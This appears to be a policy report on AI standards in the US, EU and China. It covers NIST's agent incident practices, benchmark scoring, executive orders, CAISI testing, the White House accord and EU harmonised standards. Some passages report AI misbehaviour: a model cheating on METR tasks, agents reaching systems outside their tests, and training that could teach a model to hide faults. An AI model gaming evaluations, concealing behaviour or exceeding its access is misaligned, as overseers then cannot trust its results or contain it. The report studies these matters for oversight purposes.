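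Practices 5 and 6 deal with the response. Developers preserve the model and enough tamper-resistant records to reconstruct what the agent did. People verify the key facts, and models from a different family cross-check them, because models from the agent's own family may share its faults. The affected agent shuts down automatically, and similar agents pause while staff investigate. Automation matters because agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, as participants at a NIST workshop had warned in May, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

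Under practice 7, developers recover by rebuilding from versions they have verified and checking that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting anything. They can replay the incident to see whether the stronger controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, they also have to avoid accidentally reinforcing the behaviour or teaching the model to hide it.

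Practices 8 to 10 cover reporting. Developers notify the people whose systems the agent compromised, meet any legal duty to report, share further details voluntarily with CAISI and the National Security Agency, and inform the public where appropriate.

Some of these practices are easy to turn into tests. An inspector can have an agent try to reach an address that isn't on the allowlist, or time a shutdown. Replaying an incident is a particularly good test because it uses a real failure, which the controls either catch or miss.

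Other practices depend on judgment. Inspectors could disagree about whether an allowlist was "possible", and confirming that senior leaders were satisfied with a risk would not show whether they should have been. The word "significant" is even harder to test, because the agencies ask each organisation to set its own severity criteria and list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until the agencies agree on a scale, two companies could have the same event and only one would record a control incident. Incident counts would then be a poor way to compare the companies, and might even make the more careful one look worse.

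The agencies are just as loose about the timing of reports, asking developers to share details with the public as early as feasible. By contrast, a Senate bill described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* would give big AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report a security incident. That deadline is testable once it is clear when the 72 hours start. The difference matters in practice, since OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga.

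He also says that the layers developers should monitor under the practices leave out the accounts and access tokens that an agent uses to act on other people's systems. That seems a real gap, although a security vendor has an interest in finding gaps. His other objection is that the definition of a control incident excludes an agent hijacked by an attacker. This is less serious, because the existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident can cover hijacking, and NIST is planning new guidance on attacks against AI systems. Keeping the categories separate also helps investigators, who need to know whether to look for an intruder or a fault in the agent.

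### One model, several scores

A numerical requirement can still lead to disputes, because the result can depend on how the test is scored. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

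Counting the cheated attempts as failures lowers the time horizon, and counting them as successes raises it. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and it had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But better tasks would not settle how to score cheating. A customer who wants honest work would count a cheated task as a failure. An investigator who wants to know whether the model stays within its limits would treat the cheating as the main finding and want it reported separately. A law that applied to models with a horizon above 40 hours would cover GPT-5.6 Sol under two of the three scorings and exempt it under the other.

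GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, also received two very different scores on the same day in September. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation, it scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another one. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The second harness had features, designed by OpenAI, for managing the information the model keeps in view during a long task.

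Neither score is a mistake. The standard harness is better for comparing models because every developer gets the same one, and the foundation treats that result as the like-for-like figure. The higher score may be more informative for a safety test, since people who use a model, including those who misuse it, will look for the harness that gets the most out of it. If a standard set a required score without naming the harness, each side could quote the figure that suited it.

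An accuracy requirement can also be ambiguous, because it could refer to accuracy on a fixed set of questions or on similar questions in general. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in February 2026 NIST published guidance that separates the two. If a model answers 480 of 600 questions correctly, its accuracy on that set is exactly 80%. As an estimate for similar questions, 80% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the 600 are an independent random sample. But suppose they consist of 60 scenarios with ten questions each, and the model gets either all ten right or all ten wrong. Then there are only 60 independent results, and the margin grows to about 10 points. A company required to reach 75% would pass on the fixed set, but its model's accuracy on similar questions might be below 75%.

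### Keeping the questions secret

A model can also score well because its developer trained it on the test. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a certain kind of question, but it has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test questions because they were in its training data. It will get all of that quarter right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 70%. The extra ten points reflect no additional ability. This can happen without dishonesty, because developers collect training data from the internet, where many tests are public.

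In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that sequesters its test data so that developers can't see the questions or train on them. Experts in a field submit an original dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Developers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same measures, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. NIST supplies the data, the metrics and the scoring, so a company can't choose a scoring method that favours its model.

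The programme is still in its initial phase, and its tasks have little to do with most questions of safety or control. The first three NIST announced involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. They measure how well a model performs, not whether it refuses dangerous requests or stays within its limits. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part.

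Keeping test questions secret also becomes less effective as the test is reused. If a developer can submit twenty versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score, some of the gain will be luck with those particular questions, even though nobody has seen them. NIST can reduce the problem by limiting submissions or regularly replacing the questions, but new questions take experts time to write.

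Secrecy also makes mistakes in a test harder to find. When a test is public, outsiders can point out wrong answers marked as correct. A developer that disputes its score on a sequestered test has to trust NIST's checking or ask to see the questions, which NIST can't show without spoiling them for the next test.

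## What has the United States government done to set AI standards?

Since 2023, two administrations have gone beyond NIST's tests, producing a risk framework, several executive orders, testing agreements with developers and an accord that six companies signed at the White House. Nearly all of this work has been voluntary for the companies that build AI, and most of the binding parts apply to federal agencies.

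### The Risk Management Framework

In a 2020 law, Congress ordered NIST to write an AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. The framework is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

A hospital that wants software to sort patients by urgency governs throughout the process by writing a policy, training its staff and naming the people who will answer for the software. It maps by recording what the software is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. For example, software trained mostly on data from middle-aged men might miss a heart attack in an older woman. The hospital measures by comparing the software's rankings with those of senior nurses on past patients, separately for each group of patients, and keeps checking after the launch. It manages by deciding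 whether to go ahead, fixing the worst faults first and giving someone the authority to switch the software off. If the checks reveal an unforeseen risk, the staff go back to mapping.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. If triage software wrongly ranks 2% of emergencies as minor, one hospital could install it and another could reject it, and both would be following the framework. ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves this decision to each organisation, but NIST doesn't certify anyone against its framework.

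NIST has tried to extend the framework's reach through "crosswalks", tables that match its parts to those of other documents. A company that follows one document can use a crosswalk to see how much of another it already meets. One of the first two crosswalks covered guidance on AI risk management from ISO and the IEC. The other covered several documents, including the European Union's AI Act, which was then a proposal.

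State law can also give the framework some force. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 provides a form of safe harbour. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's version of the framework for generative AI or a similar framework.

### Promises and a reporting duty

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies promised security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". O'Brien and Miller, reporting for the Associated Press, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

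President Biden went further that October with Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to make developers of the largest models report to the government. Developers had to share their safety test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but they didn't have to pass the tests or get permission before releasing the model.

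This reporting duty is the clearest example of a binding federal requirement on frontier developers, but it was a small part of a long order. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, classifies the order as applying mainly to government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty.

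Biden's order also directed NIST to write a plan for work on AI standards abroad. NIST released a draft on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. The plan was meant to promote consensus standards on matters such as terminology, data handling, verification of AI systems and risk management. It guided officials who work with standards bodies such as ISO and placed no requirements on developers.

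### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with it the following August. The institute drafted guidance on the misuse of models, tested models before release with its British counterpart, and helped host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco.

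In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. CAISI became the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing and research on commercial AI. It put more emphasis on national security but gained no power to require developers to have their models tested. Like the institute, the international network has dropped "safety" from its name, which now refers to "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science".

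CAISI can test some models without anyone's permission. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone can download and run the models. CAISI has evaluated several of them, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. But CAISI can examine an American company's unreleased model only with the company's consent.

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let government evaluators assess their models before public release and test them again afterwards (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Some of the testing takes place in classified settings, with experts from several agencies. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see roughly what a criminal could do with the model after getting past them.

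By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, giving it a good deal of experience. CAISI neither approves nor blocks releases, so the number of evaluations doesn't measure how many models were safe enough to release.

CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to help agents work securely on behalf of their users and work with one another. Agreeing on a common format for agents' messages is a coordination game, so bringing developers together may be enough. Security is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, so publishing a standard may not be enough to make developers pay for security.

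Government purchasing could supply some of the missing pressure. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, evaluate AI systems before agencies acquire them. The White House had already used purchasing to impose what amounts to an ethics standard. In July 2025 it ordered agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The order binds agencies and affects only developers that want to sell to them. Neutrality also needs a test, and writing one involves the same kind of choice as writing a test for fairness.

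### What Executive Order 14409 orders

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the official text of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Most of the order concerns cybersecurity. It gives the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 30 days to issue Binding Operational Directives, which only federal agencies must obey, to protect civilian federal systems. The Treasury must also form a clearinghouse, which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can choose to join, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

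Section 3, on frontier models, gives a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold after consulting several other officials. The agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, when they develop the process, but the order does not list either official among those the NSA director must consult about the threshold.

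The same agencies must design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners might be banks or power companies that need time to repair their systems before attackers get the model.

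The 30 days count back from the date a developer gives the model to early users such as banks. Some press reports wrongly counted from the public release. If a developer plans to give the model to banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, government access could start on 1 September, two months before the public release. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials a single day would still fit the description.

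An earlier draft had a 90-day window, and Trump put off signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order. They had little reason to object, because section 3 expressly rules out using the order to create any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

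The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This enforces laws that already applied to everyone and doesn't set a standard for developers. Because it targets people who intend to break in, it may do little about an AI agent that breaks in without instructions.

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the threshold and then decides which models have crossed it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It also objects that the order contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, and that NIST publish criteria for partners. The agencies would still make the final decision.

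A test of hacking ability should be kept secret for several good reasons, including that attackers could learn from it. But these research centres already do secure work for the Defense Department, so secrecy is no reason to leave them out. Liu admits that another assessor would take time and resources, which is a real drawback when the whole window is 30 days at most.

### A framework without a public text

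On 3 August, a White House official said that the voluntary framework for testing whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks had been finished by its 1 August deadline. Talks on the next steps had begun, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

The White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies that week but declined to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about this. The secrecy seems harder to justify for the framework than for the benchmark. The government could keep the benchmark secret and still publish the rules for testing, such as who may take part, how long it takes and what happens to the results. A small developer that can't read those rules has trouble preparing for the test or deciding whether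 to volunteer.

The August framework isn't a technical standard because it hasn't been published. Buyers can't cite it in contracts, and courts can't easily use it as evidence of what a careful developer does.

### The accord, clause by clause

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, subtitled *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

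The accord opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies that train and deploy frontier models then commit to four layers of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail.

The first layer is "robust internal controls", under which each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. Companies must also ensure that their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. This requirement is the closest the accord comes to a control standard. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects it to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI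 had disclosed, in which models reached systems outside their tests.

The other layers check those controls. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

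An inspector could confirm that the team, the auditor and the committee exist, but would find it much harder to confirm that the controls are "robust", because the accord doesn't define the word. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore commission very different audits and both say they had complied. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish their findings.

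The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The last clause reads, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The signatories promise to carry out the steps whether or not they are codified.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for a breach, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that it lets companies "define what counts as safety". Her reading is fair, since the companies choose the controls and will write the best practices themselves.

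The accord still improves on the 2023 promises in one respect, by making a board committee responsible for acting on an outside tester's findings. The earlier promises left unclear who inside a company would do this. A public promise may also carry some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to have had an independent audit might face a case. But such a case would punish the false claim, so it would be harder to act against a company that openly dropped its audits.

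### A task force and a change of name

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee for coordinating policy, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

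STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the Force has 120 days to examine AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The Force will also study how companies report AI incidents and how the government could respond better under its existing powers, which suggests that the government is not starting with new legislation.

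Clayton may allow the leading developers to set up a self-regulatory organisation, which would write safety and security standards for its members and enforce them, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. He knows the model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar body for stockbrokers. Such an organisation could give the accord the penalties it lacks if the government made membership compulsory.

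On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications wherever the law permits. CAISI changed its own name that autumn. The NSA's counterpart is now the Super Intelligence Security Center, according to National Law Review. For now, the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, so the change doesn't affect which systems any law covers. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition to Congress. If Congress adopted one, it could matter more than the new name because it might change which systems existing laws cover.

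CAISI and NIST have meanwhile continued their technical work. More than 400 people attended the workshop on AI incidents that preceded October's ten practices for controlling agents. NIST now plans a standing community on the subject and a task group on monitoring and containing agents, according to MeriTalk. On 24 November CAISI asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

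Uplift is the extra ability a model gives its user. If 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with an ordinary web search, and 35 of 100 similar novices complete it with a model's help, the uplift is 15 percentage points. An agreed way to measure uplift would let officials compare models by how much they help someone do harm.

### Which roles has the government taken?

| Federal act | Main role | Whom it binds |
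|---|---|---|
| Risk Management Framework, 2023 | Convener | Nobody |
| Reporting duty, 2023 to January 2025 | Regulator | Developers of the largest models |
| Plan for global engagement, 2024 | Convener | Nobody outside government |
| Order on buying language models, 2025 | Buyer | Agencies, and vendors through their contracts |
| CAISI's evaluations and testing agreements | Measurer | No developer has to take part |
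| AI Agent Standards Initiative, 2026 | Convener | Nobody |
| Order 14409: cyber directives | Regulator of its own agencies | Civilian federal agencies |
| Order 14409 and August framework: model tests | Measurer, with part of a referee's job | No developer has to take part |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Convener | Nobody in law |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Convener | Nobody so far |
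| Incident practices and uplift draft, autumn 2026 | Convener and measurer | Nobody |

The table largely supports the claim that the government leads on measurement but hardly at all on binding requirements. A company that sells nothing to the government could refuse every federal test, sign no agreements and release a frontier model without breaching any act in the table that is still in force.

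The claim holds only for general-purpose AI, however. Regulators of particular industries have kept their powers, which often cover software. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, has to authorise many kinds of medical AI before anyone can sell them. The hospital's sorting software might well need the agency's approval, even though the language model it runs on would not need any federal approval of its own.

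The government's lead on measurement also has limits. CAISI has had unusual access to unreleased models only because developers agreed to it, and it does this work on about $10 million a year. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing safety reports on certain systems, according to an Associated Press report carried by América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Unpublished results can still help developers and security agencies, but hospitals and insurers can't use them to choose between models.

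The same report gives car safety as a contrast. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards.

The NSA director's decision on whether a model is "covered" is the closest the federal government comes to a referee's ruling. An official applies a threshold to a particular model and tells its developer the result. But the decision is only about how dangerous the model could be in a cyberattack. No federal agency currently has the job of deciding whether a frontier model developer's precautions are good enough, or whether a rival's are better.

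## How do the European Union and China turn AI standards into legal duties?

The European Union and China both give AI standards legal force that American standards mostly lack. In the EU, a private committee writes the standard, and the law presumes that a company following it complies with its requirements. In China, the government issues the standard and can make it compulsory.

### From Article 14 to a presumption

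The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including software that ranks job applicants or sorts emergency patients by urgency. Article 14, on human oversight, is the closest the Act comes to a control standard. It requires the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists what this involves: overseers should understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, override it when necessary, and be able to halt it in a safe state.

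A nurse using the hospital's triage software would need to notice that a ranking looked wrong, move the patient up the list, and switch the software off without losing track of who was waiting. Article 14 doesn't specify how often the nurse has to catch a mistake. The Act leaves such detail to technical standards. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of increasing detail: the general duty that the legislature sets, the standard or regulation that explains what the duty means for a technology, and the features and tests that a developer builds.

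The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests standards under Regulation 1025/2012, the general EU law on standardisation. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, for ten groups of AI standards, including one on human oversight. The associations could have refused the request. The Commission replaced it in 2025 to fit the final AI Act.

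Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, assigned human oversight to its working group on foundational and societal aspects. At first, a single draft covered human oversight, logging and transparency. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, still cited that draft in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which it issued to help companies until the standard was ready. By July 2026 the committee had split the draft into three, according to a Luxembourg government list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The part on human oversight is now prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a draft.

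National bodies then collect comments in a public enquiry. DIN, the German body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft's requirements and guidance are not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Such a general text is unlikely to specify how long a triage nurse should have to question a ranking, so the provider will probably still decide that.

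After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews its substance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the standard accurately reflects the law, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A system that conforms to the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. If the provider followed the standard, an inspector who doubts the triage software must show that it breaches Article 14. A provider who ignores the standard may still comply, but has to show this some other way.

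### Testing whether the nurse is in charge

A standard could turn Article 14 into a checklist. An inspector would confirm that the software has a stop button, a manual that lists its limits and an on-screen warning against trusting it too much. The software could pass every check even if nurses approved whatever it proposed.

An inspector would learn more from a trial. Suppose the inspector gives nurses 200 made-up patients and arranges for the software to rank 20 of them wrongly. Similar nurses working without the software rank 18 of those 20 correctly, but the nurses using it correct only 8. Human oversight has failed for 12 patients, for about 10 of them probably because the nurses trusted the software over their own judgement.

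Trials like this are expensive, and the result for experienced nurses may not hold for new ones. It also matters who decides whether correcting 8 out of 20 is enough, because that decision affects how many patients wait too long.

### Overruling the standards writers

Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the law it is meant to support. The Commission consults experts or a committee of national officials, then decides whether to cite the standard in full, cite it with a restriction, or refuse to cite it. It can also restrict or withdraw an existing citation. In January 2015, for example, it cited a standard for earth-moving machinery but withheld the presumption of conformity from the clause on the driver's view.

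Suppose the human oversight standard treated a stop button as sufficient. If a member state objected, the Commission could cite the rest of the standard but exclude that clause. Companies could still follow the clause but would get no legal benefit from doing so. The Commission could not rewrite the clause itself, so it would have to ask CEN and CENELEC for a revision.

Article 41 of the AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". The standards bodies must first have refused the Commission's request, missed the deadline, delivered a standard that doesn't match the request, or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject and none expected within a reasonable time. National officials vote on the text. Common specifications create the same presumption as a harmonised standard, and a provider that departs from them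 must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

These powers probably have some effect even when nobody uses them, because a committee that wants its work cited has to consider what the Commission will accept. The Commission also sees some drafts early. JTC 21 finished its draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it, with a revised scope, to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

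### How much of a referee is the Commission?

The Commission does part of a referee's job when it decides whether a standard is good enough to cite. But it usually has only one candidate, so it accepts or rejects that standard and seldom chooses between rivals. It also compares the standard with the Act, not with the best available practice, so it should cite a standard that barely satisfies Article 14 even if someone has a better method.

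Citing a standard doesn't show which companies follow it. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring software, providers check their own systems and national authorities supervise them. If triage software is also a medical device, its provider follows the assessment procedure in medical device law, which often involves an outside assessor.

European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and expanded the powers of the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both the model and the system. It can order a company to give it access to a system, fine the company for breaking the rules, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or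 turnover if the company defies it. The Commission is also responsible for any independent assessment such a system needs before sale.

For these systems, the Commission requests the standard, decides whether to cite it, may assess the product against it and can punish the provider. It is a regulator that also acts as referee, and separating those roles might reassure a company disputing a ruling. The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

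The AI Act treats frontier models differently, letting their developers rely for now on a code of practice that the Commission assesses for adequacy. The Omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect, and they create no presumption of conformity. The European system of harmonised standards is therefore so far mostly a precedent for AI in particular uses, and offers less guidance on how to judge a frontier developer's safety practices.

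### Late standards, later duties

The Commission first set a deadline of April 2025 for the standards. In its second request, it moved the deadline to August 2026, when most high-risk duties were due to begin, according to slides from the Council of the EU. Even if JTC 21 had met the new deadline, companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to publish, without a final vote, any draft standard that gets enough support in the public enquiry, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They called the measure exceptional and temporary. The committee deals with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but if a hospital finds a serious fault in the human oversight draft, the faulty clause could be published, and perhaps cited, before anyone corrects it.

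The first result was EN 18286, a quality management standard that CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026. It mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, and like ISO/IEC 42001, it applies to the organisation. Its effect is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claimed in announcing that "This standard changes everything." The Commission cited the standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. As of December 2026, it appears to be the only AI Act standard that has been cited.

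Sales listings show that the other drafts are behind schedule. The logging draft was due to enter public enquiry in February 2025 but entered it 15 months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The cybersecurity draft was eight months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited 14 October 2026 |
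| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Entered public enquiry 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German enquiry closed 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Entered public enquiry 7 May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | In development, July 2026 |

JTC 21 has published 18 documents, according to Luxembourg's list. One sets out the competences of professional AI ethicists, but providers needed a standard on human oversight more urgently.

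The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. According to its preamble, the late standards were one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected. Duties for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, begin on 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

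The Commission had first proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Companies would not have had to comply without guidance, but a slow committee could have delayed the duties. With fixed dates, the duties begin whether or not the committee has finished the standards.

The delay will also have effects after 2027. If a provider puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them until it makes a significant change. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without complying. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

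Late standards could also make it more expensive to bring some products to market. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements for such systems, from risk management to cybersecurity. EN 18286 is not enough, because it covers quality management, which comes under a different part of the Act. If neither the other standards nor common specifications are ready when the duties for these products begin in August 2028, the manufacturers will have to pay an outside assessor, even though the standards are voluntary.

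The Commission also did not use Article 41 to fill the gap. The standards were late, but drafts were moving forward, so it may have been hard to argue that none would come within a reasonable time. The Commission would also have needed experts to write the specifications, and most of them were already working for JTC 21, so its power to replace the standards writers was of limited use.

### Should private bodies decide questions of rights?

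Critics object that private associations are deciding how much protection people get. If the human oversight standard allowed a checklist where a trial was needed, a patient could lose some of the protection Article 14 was meant to give, without a vote by any elected body. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, received a complaint about the Commission's handling of the process. By then, the Commission had met the complainant's representatives to discuss the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the committee.

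The public also has trouble checking the work. The German body charges at least €105.20 for the human oversight draft. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to release several harmonised standards, mostly on toys, to two non-profit groups because the public had an overriding interest in seeing them. The Court's reasoning should help people read AI standards that the Commission has cited, but by then it is too late to change the draft.

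Defenders can reply that the standards don't replace the law. A court can still find that the triage software breaches Article 14, and inadequate attention to fundamental rights is one of the grounds for common specifications. Consumer and trade union organisations also take part in JTC 21's work, and the committee has a task group on inclusiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Such groups can comment and propose text, but the national standards bodies vote.

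Deckenbrunnen and colleagues defend leaving some questions open for a different reason. They argue that nobody can remove all legal uncertainty in advance, and that a moderate amount is useful because it makes developers, auditors and officials work out together what the law means in practice. Fixing the answer too early could stop them learning. That seems right for a subject as unsettled as human oversight, but a large provider with a legal department can handle uncertainty more easily than a small one.

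The objection is strongest against thresholds. Engineers are well placed to design the trial with 20 wrong rankings, but a legislature or an accountable official should decide how many of them the nurses must catch. The European procedure doesn't separate the two decisions. The Commission can send back a bad threshold, but only by judging the whole clause against a law that sets no number.

### China's mandatory standards

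Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, counted references to regulatory approaches in official documents from 2017 to 2024 and found that China put the most emphasis on binding legislation, with 37.9% of the references. But these counts don't show how the rules take effect. In China, much of the practical detail is in standards.

China's Standardization Law divides national standards into mandatory ones, whose numbers begin with GB, and recommended ones, marked GB/T. Mandatory standards may cover health, the safety of people and property, national security, the environment and basic economic and social management. Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that does not meet a mandatory standard. In the European Union, by contrast, a company can choose not to follow a harmonised standard and prove compliance in another way.

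TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes many of the standards that matter for AI. Companies and universities help draft them under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which also enforces many of the rules that the standards support. China has no counterpart to the European arrangement, in which an outside body proposes a standard and a public authority decides whether to accept it.

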